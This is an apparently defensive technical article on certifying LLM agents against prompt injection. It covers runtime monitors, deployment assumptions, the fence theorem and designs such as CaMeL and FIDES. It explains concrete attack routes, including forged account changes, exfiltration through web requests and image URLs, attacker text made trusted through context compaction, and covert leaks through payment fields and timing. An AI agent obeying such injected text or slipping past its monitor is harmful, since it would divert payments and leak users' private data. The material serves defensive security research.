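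Checking contracts during a run seems to work well where the rules concern tool calls. On customer-service tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Xiao and colleagues' ContrAgent raised the share of forbidden requests blocked from 32 to 98 percent, while completion of permitted tasks fell only from 91 to 90 percent. Putting the rules in the prompt instead blocked 94 percent but cut completion to 64 percent. With a weaker model, ContrAgent still blocked 98 percent, but completion fell to 68 percent, because a monitor cannot make the model better at the task.

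In replays of recorded prompt injection attacks on 22 models, the contracts cut the attack success rate from 18.0 to 5.3 percent. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82 percent made no malicious tool call. Some of these only diverted the agent from its task, and others succeeded through the text of its answer.

Contracts can also score completion and compliance together. On another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 completed 25 to 60 percent of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain. It completed no task in all four attempts without breaking a rule. Most of that gap came from a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without this rule, the joint scores were 59, 26 and 19 percent in the three domains.

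Anyone can make a contract easier to satisfy by assuming more, because an implication is true whenever its first part is false. This matters for certificates because assuming that no attacker ever emails the assistant, for example, would make injection resistance trivial. ContrAgent checks that some possible environment could satisfy each assumption, but it cannot check that the buyer's office does. It also has access only to what passes through the tools, so it can confirm that the database returned one well-formed account number, but not whose account it is. Finally, it relies on the surrounding program to report events accurately, a limitation that Xiao and colleagues acknowledge.

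### The operational design domain

Makers of automated cars specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which a car is designed to drive itself, such as the types of road and weather. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines this domain for an agent as a certified subset W_ODD of W, the set of all world states that the agent could reach. Three of the domain's dimensions follow existing practice: the physical surroundings, what the sensors can perceive, and context such as the time of day. The paper adds two for agents that work inside institutions, covering who may authorize what and which social or privacy limits apply. The agent's guarantees no longer hold once it leaves the domain, however capable it is.

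The invoice assistant's domain could cover English invoices for less than $20,000 from existing suppliers, on days when the order database is online. Staff would handle anything else. Bensalem and colleagues also allow different degrees of autonomy inside the domain, by restricting which tools the agent can use or how many steps it can take before a checkpoint. A $15,000 payment might be inside the domain but still need a person's approval.

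A domain is most useful when the deployment can check that a case falls within it before acting. Checking the size of a payment is easy, but checking whether someone has tampered with the database is not, so the absence of tampering has to remain an assumption. A narrower domain makes the certificate easier to earn but leaves more work for people. The certificate should state how it counts invoices that the assistant hands over to them, because otherwise an assistant that hands over every invoice would pass.

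### Seven assumptions behind a security proof

Dongol's theorems about relative security apply only if the deployment satisfies seven assumptions. These assumptions are also a good checklist for agents without such a proof.

*Trusted execution* means that a trusted program runs the plan and the model cannot skip or alter its steps. For the invoice assistant, an ordinary program would look up each order and schedule the payment, using the model only to read the invoice. The basic agent loop breaks this assumption because the model chooses every call. A developer could also break it by letting the model rewrite the plan when a step fails. Neither half of the joint claim then holds, because an injected instruction can make the model leave out a payment or add one.

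*Complete mediation* is the assumption that the model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor, which decides on one request at a time. Dongol gives an unmonitored browser as an example of how this can fail. If the invoice assistant had a browser logged in to the bank's website, it could pay anyone without using the payment tool. Parallel calls are a less obvious problem. If the assistant requests two payments for the same order at once, and the monitor checks both before recording either, it may allow both despite the rule against paying twice. Incomplete mediation undermines injection resistance, though the assistant may still pay suppliers on time.

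The *mediated reads* assumption is that the monitor must allow each read before the untrusted text reaches the model. This matters if the monitor withdraws dangerous tools when such text arrives. An email program that puts previews of new messages into the model's prompt would break the assumption, because the attacker's text would reach the model while it still had every tool. This failure also affects injection resistance. Dongol notes that the AgentDojo benchmark's software satisfies both this assumption and complete mediation, since it checks every call and fetch before carrying it out.

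A deployment has *silent denials* if a refused call has no effect that the attacker can see. If the invoice assistant automatically told senders that a payment was over the approval limit, an attacker could find the limit by requesting different amounts. In one of Dongol's examples, an injected call to an internal tool reveals a private setting, because the error message shows whether the user had enabled that tool. Without silent denials, the disclosure part of injection resistance no longer holds, but the payment rules and task completion are unaffected.

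*Limited observation* means that the attacker does not see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps. Some of the theorems also require that the attacker does not see the timing of those steps. Even showing the user a report can break this assumption if the report contains an image from the attacker's server. The user's computer requests the image when it displays the report, and the image's web address can carry stolen data. Suppliers also see when their payments arrive, so a certificate that treats them as possible attackers cannot assume that timing is hidden. If this assumption fails, again only the limits on disclosure are at risk.

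The *fresh sessions* assumption is that starting a new session clears everything the model has kept from untrusted content, including anything stored outside the visible conversation. For example, the invoice assistant might start a new session for each email and regain its payment tool each time. If it also kept a memory file with notes on earlier emails, an instruction planted in one of those emails could return along with the tool. One of Dongol's agents has a similar flaw. It regains its sending tool while an old email is still in the model's context, and then sends a new private report to the attacker. If the assumption is false, the certificate can fail on both security and task performance, because an old note might cause a forbidden disclosure or lead the assistant to believe that an order is in dispute.

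Finally, *trusted channels* are sources that the attacker cannot write to. For the invoice assistant, these are the user's requests and the order database. Dongol points out that even the user's own calendar is not a trusted source if it accepts invitations from outsiders. Both halves depend on this assumption, and it is especially hard to notice when it fails.

### A trusted record that outsiders can change

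Suppose the firm's staff update the account on file when a supplier emails new bank details. An attack could go like this:

1. The attacker emails the accounts department, posing as a supplier, and announces a new bank account.
2. A clerk finds the email plausible and replaces the account on file.
3. A genuine invoice from the supplier falls due.
4. The assistant looks up the order, and the database returns the right amount and the attacker's account.
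5. The assistant schedules the payment. The monitor compares it with the lookup, finds a match and allows it.
6. The assistant reports that it has paid the invoice.

The attack can succeed without the assistant ever seeing the attacker's email. The assistant's run passes the completion test because the payment queue holds the right amount for the account on file. It passes the security test because the payment matches an earlier lookup. Relative security also holds, since the reference agent would make the same payment, and ContrAgent would leave the contract active. Both halves of the joint claim are true as written, even though the supplier has not been paid.

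Further tests of the assistant would not reveal the problem, because the fault is in how the firm maintains its records. Training the clerk to spot suspicious emails helps only if the forgeries look different from real notices. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, proved a limit for any system that sees only text and has no evidence of who wrote it:

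p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

Here p_L is the probability that the system accepts an account number from a legitimate record, and p_A is the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's record. P_L and P_A are the distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases, and TV is again the total variation distance between them. If an attacker perfectly imitates the format and content of real notices, this distance is 0 and the system accepts forged notices exactly as often as genuine ones. The theorem is about software, but the same limit applies to a clerk who judges by the email alone.

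The firm therefore needs a channel the attacker does not control. A clerk could call the supplier on a phone number the firm recorded before the email arrived. If the database also stores a record of each call, the payment tool can refuse any account that changed without a recorded call. This replaces a broad assumption about the whole database with a narrower one, that the attacker cannot intercept the call or change the stored phone number. The check also delays payments to suppliers who really have changed banks, so the completion test has to allow for this.

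The clerk could also be another AI agent that updates supplier records from incoming email. Even if the invoice assistant lacks permission to edit the database, the certificate has to cover every person and system that can edit it.

### How memory breaks an assumption

Long-running agents also turn untrusted text into trusted text by themselves. When the conversation approaches the model's length limit, the surrounding program has a model summarize the earlier turns, and the agent continues from the summary. This is called *compaction*. Fei and colleagues studied how it affects security tools that use the user's request to determine what the agent may do. One such tool, Progent, reads the latest message labeled as the user's and writes a policy listing the permitted tools and inputs.

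When Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding agents, automatically compact a conversation, they put the summary where a tool like Progent looks for the user's request. They did this in all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded. The summary may contain the user's words, extracts from documents and the attacker's text, all labeled as coming from the user. In one banking example, the user asked only about spending in March, and Progent blocked a transfer prompted by an injected instruction. The summary then listed the blocked transfer as unfinished work, and Progent wrote a new policy that permitted it.

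In a test with small, older models, injected instructions succeeded after compaction in 31 of 100 cases with Progent and in 33 of 100 with no defense. When the attacker had written an instruction, two newer models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, flagged the attacker's account as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. They rarely flagged the account when the attacker had presented it as ordinary data, as expected from the bound on text-only systems.

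The most worrying experiment resembles the invoice case. A user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked it to read a notice in which an attacker had listed a different account as plain data. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, and in 59 percent of cases when GPT-5.5 wrote the policy. Policies based on the user's own words never allowed this. When Fei and colleagues let an agent act under the summary-based policies, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

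Compaction would break the trusted-channels assumption for the invoice assistant, because text from an attacker's email could end up in what looks like the user's request. The rule that payments must match the order database would still hold, since it doesn't come from the request. But the compacted summary could widen what the assistant may disclose, or falsely state that an order is in dispute.

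Fei and colleagues propose a gate that still lets the agent read the summary but gives the policy writer only the user's messages. The messages must be complete and in their original order, and each must carry the cryptographic tag that the program attached when the message arrived. If any check fails, the resulting policy permits nothing. In 40 attacked runs in which the agent read the summary, no attacker's action succeeded. The agent completed 19 of the 40 user tasks when it received the summary as a tool result, compared with 27 without compaction.

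The gate protects injection resistance, but an attacker who can damage the stored messages can still stop the work from being completed. The gate also assumes that the program labels each message correctly when it arrives and that the agent has no access to the secret keys. A simpler filter, which only excludes messages marked as summaries, gave the policy writer the same text in all 40 runs. It failed when old messages passed through a file that the agent could edit, because an attacker could replay them.

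### Effects that the monitor can observe

Complete mediation is hard to verify unless someone first specifies what the monitor must see. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) does this for agents that test websites for security flaws. The contract lists the permitted targets, the allowed and forbidden actions, budgets, and who may receive which information. The monitor allows an action only if it satisfies all of these conditions. For example, the monitor lets an agent permitted to test one company's site request a page there that redirects to another company's site, but stops it from following the redirect.

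They prove that whatever the model attempts, the actions that get through satisfy the contract, and they checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The theorem depends on what they call the Effect Observability Assumption: every real effect of the covered kinds corresponds to an event that the monitor handles before it happens. To apply it to an actual deployment, someone has to establish three things:

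- Every effect produces a correct event. A payment event must contain the account number that the bank will use.
- Every event reaches the monitor before the action takes place, and a denied action cannot happen anyway.
- The event lists every disclosure that the contract is supposed to control.

Most of the difficulty is arguably in the assumption rather than the proof. If a monitor lets through only permitted actions, its record will contain only permitted actions, and the proof of this is a short induction. David and colleagues acknowledge this and state that Lean did not check the three conditions. The assumption is still useful because an assessor can use it to work out what to inspect. For example, a monitor in the operating system can detect that the assistant has opened an encrypted connection to the bank, but not which account it is paying. To check the account, the monitor has to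 be in the payment tool or somewhere else that handles the payment before it is encrypted.

Tools that the agent acquires later can also bypass the monitor. No general procedure can determine in advance whether an arbitrary program will attempt a forbidden action. David and colleagues therefore recommend running new tools inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where those tools can act only through the monitor.

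This model does not cover some harms, even when the monitor sees every event. The core model leaves out the content of permitted messages, so an injected instruction could make the agent hide stolen data in the reference field of a legitimate payment. Information can also leak through timing. Because a monitor can only block actions, task completion depends mostly on other assumptions.

### What completion needs

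The first completion assumption is that the mix of work stays the same. A completion rate measured under the joint claim's task distribution, D, may no longer hold if the business changes. For example, if the firm buys a foreign competitor, the assistant may start to receive invoices in unfamiliar formats and languages. Bensalem and colleagues call this environmental drift, and distinguish it from generative drift, in which the model's randomness produces previously unseen kinds of plan.

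The records must be accurate and available. If the warehouse has not yet entered yesterday's returned goods, the assistant will pay too much even though it follows every rule. If the database is offline, the assistant cannot pay at all. An attacker might also reduce availability by sending thousands of long emails, so the claim needs a limit on how much mail the attacker can send.

The certificate assumes that tools behave as their documentation describes. The payment tool might report that it has scheduled a payment that the bank later rejects, leaving the supplier unpaid even though the payment queue looks right. It might also return an error after the payment has gone through, which could lead the assistant to pay again. Dongol's proofs exclude tools whose replies depend on the query if an attacker controls those replies. This does not exclude the order database, but it would exclude a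 lookup service on each supplier's own website.

Finally, the user must state the task correctly. "This week's invoices" could mean those that arrived this week or those due this week, and an assistant that picks the wrong meaning will do the wrong task. A user's mistake can also damage security. Fei and colleagues treat any text that users paste into their messages as the users' own words, so an employee who pastes in a supplier's email gives its contents the authority of a request. Asking the assistant to "do what this notice says" has a similar effect, because it leaves the decision to whoever wrote the notice.

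### Can probabilities replace firm assumptions?

Bensalem and colleagues argue for three layers, where each layer's guarantee provides the next layer's assumption. Each layer has a probability of meeting its guarantee, whereas most contracts treat an assumption as either true or false. The *user layer* checks the plan against the user's intent and the rules. The *operational layer* checks whether the current situation is inside the operational design domain. The *functional layer* checks the actions as they happen.

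They separate the layers because the necessary information arrives at different times. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms, one of which turns out to be closed for a clinical procedure. Checking the instruction alone could not have revealed the closure. Similarly, an invoice assistant could check its plan against company policy, then whether the database is online, and then each payment.

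If the layers meet their guarantees with probabilities p_U, p_O and p_F, the probability that all three do is at least

p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

If each of the three layers works with probability 0.99, all three work with probability at least 0.97, even if they tend to fail together. A second bound in the paper is meant to be tighter, but it adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together, which is a mistake. If one fault makes all three layers fail 10 percent of the time and nothing else goes wrong, the first bound gives 0.7. Adding 0.1 for each of the three pairs gives 1.0, but the true probability is 0.9. The formula would also have to subtract the probability that all three fail at once. A certificate should not use the second bound as printed, particularly if several layers rely on the same language model.

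The argument for exactly three layers is also less convincing for office software than for robots. The paper's functional layer deals with collisions and physical force, which don't arise for the invoice assistant. A single monitor can check the request, the database and the payment just before the money moves. Bensalem and colleagues would answer that such a monitor recreates the stages inside one component. That is reasonable, but it supports separate checks more than separate layers.

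They concede that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably, because the steps of a run depend on one another and each new model requires new estimates. They also acknowledge that the architecture certifies safety but does not address task performance.

The proposed "robust contracts" would let a guarantee weaken gradually as the environment moves further from the one assumed. This requires a way to measure the distance between behaviors, which does not yet exist for the meanings that language models handle. Robust contracts might suit a database that is a few minutes out of date, but they do not suit account numbers, because one wrong digit is as bad as ten.

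If the joint claim fails on at most a fraction ε of mornings when the assumptions hold, and the assumptions fail on a fraction δ of mornings, the overall failure rate is at most ε + δ. The firm can estimate δ from its logs for database outages, but not for forged account changes, because an attacker chooses when those happen.

### How each assumption is supported

An assessor needs to know why anyone should believe each assumption. For a well-designed version of the invoice assistant, the support could look like this:

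| Support | Assumption | What provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced by construction | Trusted execution | An ordinary program runs a fixed plan. |
| | Complete mediation | The assistant has no browser, bank login or other route around the monitor, which handles calls one at a time. |
| | Mediated reads | The program fetches an email only after the monitor allows it. |
| | Silent denials | Refusals go to an internal log and never to a sender. |
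| | Fresh sessions | Each email gets a new session with no memory file. |
| | Trusted channel for the user's request | Only logged-in staff can submit requests, and the policy writer receives their exact words. |
| Checked at runtime | Work inside the operational design domain | The program checks the supplier, language and amount of each invoice. |
| | Available records | The program confirms that the database is online and recently updated. |
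| | Confirmed account changes | The payment tool looks for the record of a phone call. |
| | Tools that behave as documented | The firm compares scheduled payments with its bank statement. |
| | Stable mix of tasks | The firm compares recent invoices with those used in testing. |
| Accepted without proof | Accurate records | Staff enter orders and returns correctly, and attackers cannot defeat the phone check. |
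| | Limited observation | Suppliers learn nothing important from the timing of payments. |
| | Correct statement of the task | Users ask for what they want and do not paste in untrusted text. |
| | Faithful events | The monitor receives a correct description of every action. |

The same assumption can belong in a different group at another firm. If a firm keeps a memory file for its assistant, it can no longer claim that sessions start fresh by construction, and would have to check what the file contains. A claim that an assumption is enforced by construction also needs evidence, such as a review of the code and the assistant's actual permissions, and the firm has to check the claim again after a change. Some runtime checks come too late to prevent harm, such as finding a failed payment on a bank statement.

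The certificate should state the accepted assumptions in words the buyer's staff can understand. An outside assessor can examine the payment tool, but only the buyer knows whether its clerks make the phone calls.

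## Arguing from the design that injected instructions cannot act

A design argument for injection resistance assumes that an attacker can make the model request any tool call. If the software around the invoice assistant's model would still block every forbidden payment and disclosure, an assessor doesn't need to know how often the model follows instructions in an attacker's email. The guarantee then depends on ordinary code, which the assessor can read and sometimes prove correct.

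*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the principle behind such designs: once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Every design that follows this principle restricts what the agent can do and still leaves something the attacker can change.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything

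In the *plan-then-execute* pattern, the model turns the user's request into a list of tool calls before it sees any untrusted text. An ordinary program then makes those calls in order. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. The plan specifies the boss's address and two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send the email. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry cannot add another call or change the address, but it can rewrite the text of the email.

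The invoice assistant's plan could be to read the emails, look up the orders and schedule the payments. An attacker then cannot make it send the supplier list to a stranger, since no step of the plan sends email. But if the plan takes the account number from the supplier's email, an attacker can still supply a different number, and the assistant will send the money there because the plan includes a payment. Fixing the plan in advance controls which tools the assistant uses but not the values it passes to them.

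### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

In the *two-model* pattern, also called the dual LLM pattern, a privileged model receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, which the privileged model refers to only by name. The program fills in the values when it makes the calls, so nothing written in untrusted text, such as an email, can reach the privileged model.

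CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, develops this idea further. Its privileged model writes a complete computer program for the task, and a custom interpreter runs it. For the invoice assistant, the program could look like this:

```
for email in read_inbox():
    n = quarantined_model("Which order is this invoice for?", email)
    order = look_up_order(n)
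    if order.due and not order.paid:
        schedule_payment(order.account, order.amount)
```

An injected instruction can affect only `n`, the order number. It can make the quarantined model return the wrong order number or report that the email contains no invoice, but it cannot supply an account number because the program never requests one.

CaMeL's interpreter also attaches tags to values and checks them against a policy before each tool call. These tags can miss information that leaks through which branch the program takes. In one of Dongol's examples, a program sends an outsider the number 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public, so either message passes the check. But an injected instruction can make the answer depend on the user's private notes, and the outsider then learns something about those notes. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to prevent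 this leak by also giving values the tags of the conditions that led to them.

### Labeling data as trusted or untrusted

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label is T for trusted or U for untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result carries the restrictions of both. A text based on one trusted and one untrusted source is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one source and Bob, Carol and Dan may read the other, only Bob and Carol may read the result.

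A policy then uses the labels to allow or block each tool call. It allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if the decision to make the call came from trusted data. It allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient is permitted to read that data.

FIDES hides untrusted tool results in variables, as in the two-model pattern. Its planner, unlike CaMeL's, can choose to read a variable. Reading one makes the planner's whole context untrusted, and the policy then blocks consequential calls. The planner can avoid this by asking an isolated model a question with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could accept a yes-or-no answer even from an untrusted source, since the attacker controls only one bit. That answer can still be wrong, and an injected instruction can make the isolated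 model return an empty summary.

| Design | What the planning model sees | What the software blocks | What an attacker can still alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | Only the user's request until the plan is fixed | Calls outside the plan | Values passed to the planned calls |
| Two models | The request and the names of variables | Calls requested by the model that reads the email | The contents of the variables |
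| CaMeL | The request, from which it writes a program | Calls outside the program, and calls whose tags violate the policy | Values that the policy permits and, in normal mode, what the program's choices reveal |
| FIDES | Trusted data, names of variables and anything it opens | Consequential calls based on untrusted text, and messages to people who may not read the data | Permitted text and short fixed-choice answers |

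### The fence theorem

Dongol proved a general result for agents with a fixed plan. In one example, Alice asks her agent to summarize an email. The agent has already looked up her private account number, and it has a tool for fetching web pages. The email contains an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's site with the account number in the web address, which would reveal the number to the attacker. A *fence* prevents this by withdrawing the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. Alice still gets her summary because writing it doesn't require that tool.

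Let C be the set of tools the agent currently holds and R the set that the fence withdraws. The monitor follows two rules:

- It allows a call to tool t only if t ∈ C.
- When it allows an untrusted read, it replaces C with C \ R, meaning C without the tools in R.

A trusted input v, such as a message from the user, may give the agent further tools, written grant(v). The theorem has two conditions:

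1. grant(v) ∩ R = ∅ for every trusted input v, so nothing returns a withdrawn tool.
2. Every injected instruction asks for a single call to a tool in R.

If both hold and the timing follows a schedule fixed in advance, the agent is relatively secure for every plan, no matter which text the model treats as an instruction or when it obeys. This means the attacker can learn only what the same agent would also reveal, for some email, if its model ignored injected instructions.

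The proof follows one fact through the run:

untrusted text in the model's context ⇒ C ∩ R = ∅

This is true at the start because the context contains no untrusted text. Such text can enter only through an allowed read, which also removes the tools in R, and nothing restores them later. The monitor therefore denies every injected call, the attacker sees no sign of the denial, and the monitor's state does not change. The reference agent, whose model never obeys injected instructions, waits during these steps. All other steps are identical, so every run of the real agent has a matching reference run with the same secrets, emails and visible messages. Any leak from the real agent is thus also a leak from the reference agent. The proof assistant Isabelle checked the full argument, which also depends on the seven deployment assumptions.

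Because of the condition about single calls, the theorem does not cover an injected instruction that can run a small program. Such a program can overwrite a variable that the plan later sends, and so leak a secret without making a call. Because of the schedule condition, the theorem also does not cover a model that looks at a secret before deciding whether to obey. The theorem assumes an attacker who sees the content and order of messages, and it compares only runs in which the same number of messages arrives between reads, so it does not cover a secret that leaks through whether an extra message arrives.

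Removing a tool can make a relatively secure agent insecure. Suppose an agent's plan includes sending a report to an outsider, and an injected instruction can make the agent reveal the same report through a web request. The agent counts as secure because the reference agent reveals the report too. If the developer removes the sending tool but leaves the web tool, the reference agent no longer reveals the report, so the injected request now counts as a leak. An assessor therefore cannot assume that the old result still holds for a deployment with fewer permissions.

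### Where to put the fence, and what to approve

A plan can also withdraw a tool itself, with an explicit step called a lock. Dongol compares three agents that differ only in where this step comes:

- **Late fence:** read the email, read a secret, then lock the sending tool. The model can send the secret before the lock takes effect.
- **Middle fence:** read the email, lock the sending tool, then read the secret. The new secret is safe, but the model can still send private data left in memory from an earlier session.
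- **Early fence:** lock the sending tool before reading the email. The model has no chance to send anything, so the agent is secure against every injected instruction that asks for a single call.

An injected instruction includes a call that leaks data, and the model can make that call at any moment after reading the instruction. A lock placed just before the secret, as in the middle fence, can therefore come too late.

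Many tasks require an agent to use a tool after reading untrusted text, and a person's approval can allow this. The approval must cover the exact content of the call. If it covers only the tool, an injected instruction can use up the approval and send private data in the process, as in the earlier example of the blocked reply. With exact content approved, an injected message goes out only if it is identical to the approved reply, so an attacker who sees only the content and order of messages learns nothing new. An attacker who also sees timing can still learn that the private data matches the approved reply, because the injected call then sends it one step early.

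The timing leak hardly matters for the invoice assistant, but it does matter whether the clerk approves a tool or a specific call. A clerk should approve "$4,200 to the account on file for order 1187" instead of "one payment". The software must then check that the action it carries out is the one the clerk approved. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system in which one component proposes an action, another approves it and a third carries it out. When the system checked just before execution that the file to be run was still the approved one, it blocked 90.3 percent of attacks on the approval process, up from 61.3 percent without the check.

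### An invoice assistant that is safe and can still pay

Suppose the fence withdraws the payment tool when the assistant reads its first email. The theorem covers only leaks, but the monitor's first rule prevents diverted payments by blocking all payments after that email. The assistant then cannot pay suppliers either. Relative security does not reveal this problem because the reference agent also loses the tool. Starting a fresh session before each payment could restore the tool, but the assistant would still need protection against bad values carried over from the email.

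The integrity rule in the joint claim, which ties each payment to a database lookup, provides that protection and leaves the payment tool available. The short CaMeL-style program above follows this rule, and a monitor can check the rule again before each payment is sent.

Trust labels alone would not give the same result. The order number comes from an email, so it is untrusted. FIDES passes the labels of a tool's inputs on to its results, so the account number returned by the lookup would be untrusted too, even though the database is reliable. A strict policy would then block the payment. The block would address a real risk, which could be called **selection risk**. The attacker can influence which genuine orders are paid and when, even though they cannot choose who gets the money or how much.

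For example, a forged invoice could name an order whose goods have not arrived. If the program doesn't check whether payment is due, the firm will pay a real supplier too early. That is much less serious than paying a thief, but could be expensive if the supplier never delivers. The developer can reduce the risk by listing the payable orders before the assistant reads any email and letting the quarantined model choose only from that list. With 40 payable orders and a "none" option, an email can convey less than six bits of information through the model's choice.

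The system in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar step. Before the system reads any untrusted evidence, the user's trusted request fixes the kind of operation, the transaction, the permitted sources and the maximum amount. The evidence may only fill in the remaining values. Without this step, the system could pay an order the user never meant to pay, even if every value in the payment was correct for that order.

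Their system then applies a different rule to each part of the payment:

- **Payee:** several independent sources must agree.
- **Amount:** the invoiced amount must be no more than the authorized order plus a small tolerance.
- **Account:** the account must match the payee's name at the bank and appear on a list approved when the supplier was first registered.

They also proved why the account needs special treatment. Suppose an attacker can corrupt up to k sources, and let Fₖ be the set of payments that could be right given what the system has seen. A system that never makes a wrong payment may execute payment a only if

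Fₖ = {a}

If only one source gives the account number and the attacker may have corrupted it, at least two accounts remain possible, so the system must refuse. It can avoid refusing only if it has a trusted anchor, a record that the argument assumes the attacker cannot change. For the invoice assistant, the anchor is the account on file, which is protected by the phone check on account changes.

Extra sources help only if they are independent. When each source is under separate control, recovering the right value despite k corrupted sources requires more than 2k sources, so tolerating one corrupted source requires three. Pandey and colleagues count the fewest separately controlled parties an attacker would have to corrupt to remove all the evidence for a value. By this count, an email and its PDF attachment are one source. Of the 450 software packages they examined, 16 percent seemed to have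 three independent records of where the code came from, but in every case two of the three depended on GitHub.

The rule for amounts also leaves some risk. If the database gives the exact amount due, the assistant can require a match. But if a supplier delivers only part of an order, the invoice may be the only source for the price of that part, and the order gives only an upper limit. A dishonest supplier could overcharge up to that limit. The certificate should state this maximum loss instead of describing the amount as verified.

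Injected text can also reach the user through the assistant's report. A report that quotes a forged notice of new bank details could lead a clerk to change the account on file. FIDES, as evaluated, does not address this risk because it treats replies to the user as harmless. The safest solution is for ordinary code to write the report from the payment queue, without any text from the emails.

An injected instruction can still leave a supplier unpaid by making the quarantined model return "no invoice" for an email that contains one. The program can list payable orders that have no matching invoice so that a person can check them, which limits the delay but adds work.

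### What the designs cost in completed tasks

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss in the original CaMeL and FIDES evaluations at up to 30 percent of task completion on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated workplaces. The detailed FIDES results vary a lot by kind of work. Costa and colleagues ran GPT-4o, now an old model, on the benchmark's 97 user tasks without attacks, and averaged five runs:

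| Domain | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The banking result is the most relevant to invoices. Many of those tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy was designed to prevent. An invoice assistant that takes its payment details from a database should lose less performance, though nobody has measured this. With checks on, no injected instruction succeeded against any of the designs, while 152 succeeded against the basic agent without checks. Costa and colleagues reached zero by excluding a few cases that the benchmark had counted as successes, including attacks that only changed the text of an answer. If the agent's task is to write a summary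 or a report, an attack could do all its harm by changing the text.

Part of the loss came from the model's difficulty using variables. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, a model trained to reason at length, the share of travel tasks completed under FIDES rose from 41 to 68 percent.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair. It sets a protected agent working alone against an unprotected agent that, in practice, would need a person to approve its risky actions. They therefore measure how many tasks an agent completes when it may ask for at most k approvals per task:

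TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with at most k approvals) / (number of tasks)

With the model o3-mini and no approvals allowed, the basic agent completed 24.3 percent of the AgentDojo tasks and FIDES completed 50.1 percent. PRUDENTIA, which was introduced in the same paper that reports these results, completed 59.1 percent. It builds on FIDES but gives the planner the labels and policies, so the planner can avoid actions that would need approval.

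This is a fair comparison for a firm that would otherwise have a clerk approve every payment. A firm willing to run the assistant without approvals would still see a loss. The measure also assumes that people approve every legitimate action and stop every attack, although Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that frequent requests make people careless. PRUDENTIA can reduce requests by asking a person to endorse a whole document as trusted. This saves nine approvals on a ten-item to-do list, but if the person endorses a forged invoice, PRUDENTIA will treat the attacker's text as trusted.

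Protection can also increase task completion, especially under attack. On WASP, a benchmark of web tasks with planted instructions, PRUDENTIA with o4-mini completed 63.9 percent of the Reddit tasks, compared with 36.1 percent for the basic agent, and no attack succeeded. The hidden instructions never reached the planner, so they could not interfere with its work on the task. However, the tasks were easy to protect because the agent only had to comment or vote on a post, not act on what the post said.

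SOTERIA, by He and colleagues, shows that a good plan can help even when nobody is attacking. The model writes a plan with branches, and a program verifier checks that every path obeys the rules before the first tool call. If the check fails, the model gets specific error messages and tries again. A monitor then checks each call during the run, and if it blocks one, the agent can use the plan to find another way to finish.

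He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 207 tasks with four models. With Claude Opus 4.6, SOTERIA raised the share of retail tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule from 46.5 to 90.4 percent. On the long file and document tasks, it raised that share from 11.6 to 18.6 percent. But without guardrails, the agent finished 30.2 percent of those long tasks, including ones where it broke a rule, so a buyer who cares only about finished work would be worse off with SOTERIA.

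SOTERIA's runs contained no rule violations, as one would expect when the monitor enforces the same rules the evaluation uses to count violations. The result supports the claim that the enforcement works, but not that the rules are complete. He and colleagues found and corrected some wrongly written rules while checking the results. The tests covered ordinary policy violations, not injected instructions. The added planning raised the average cost of an airline task with Opus 4.6 from about $0.32 to $0.80.

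A fixed plan cannot handle some tasks that depend on untrusted text. In *ARGUS*, Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill. The agent has to get the amount and account from the bill, where an attacker may have added a note about an extra "service charge". ARGUS marks each passage the agent reads as benign or anomalous. Before a consequential action, it traces each input back to the passages that support it. If any support comes from an anomalous passage, ARGUS checks whether the benign passages alone would justify the same action. It also checks that the action stays within the user's original request.

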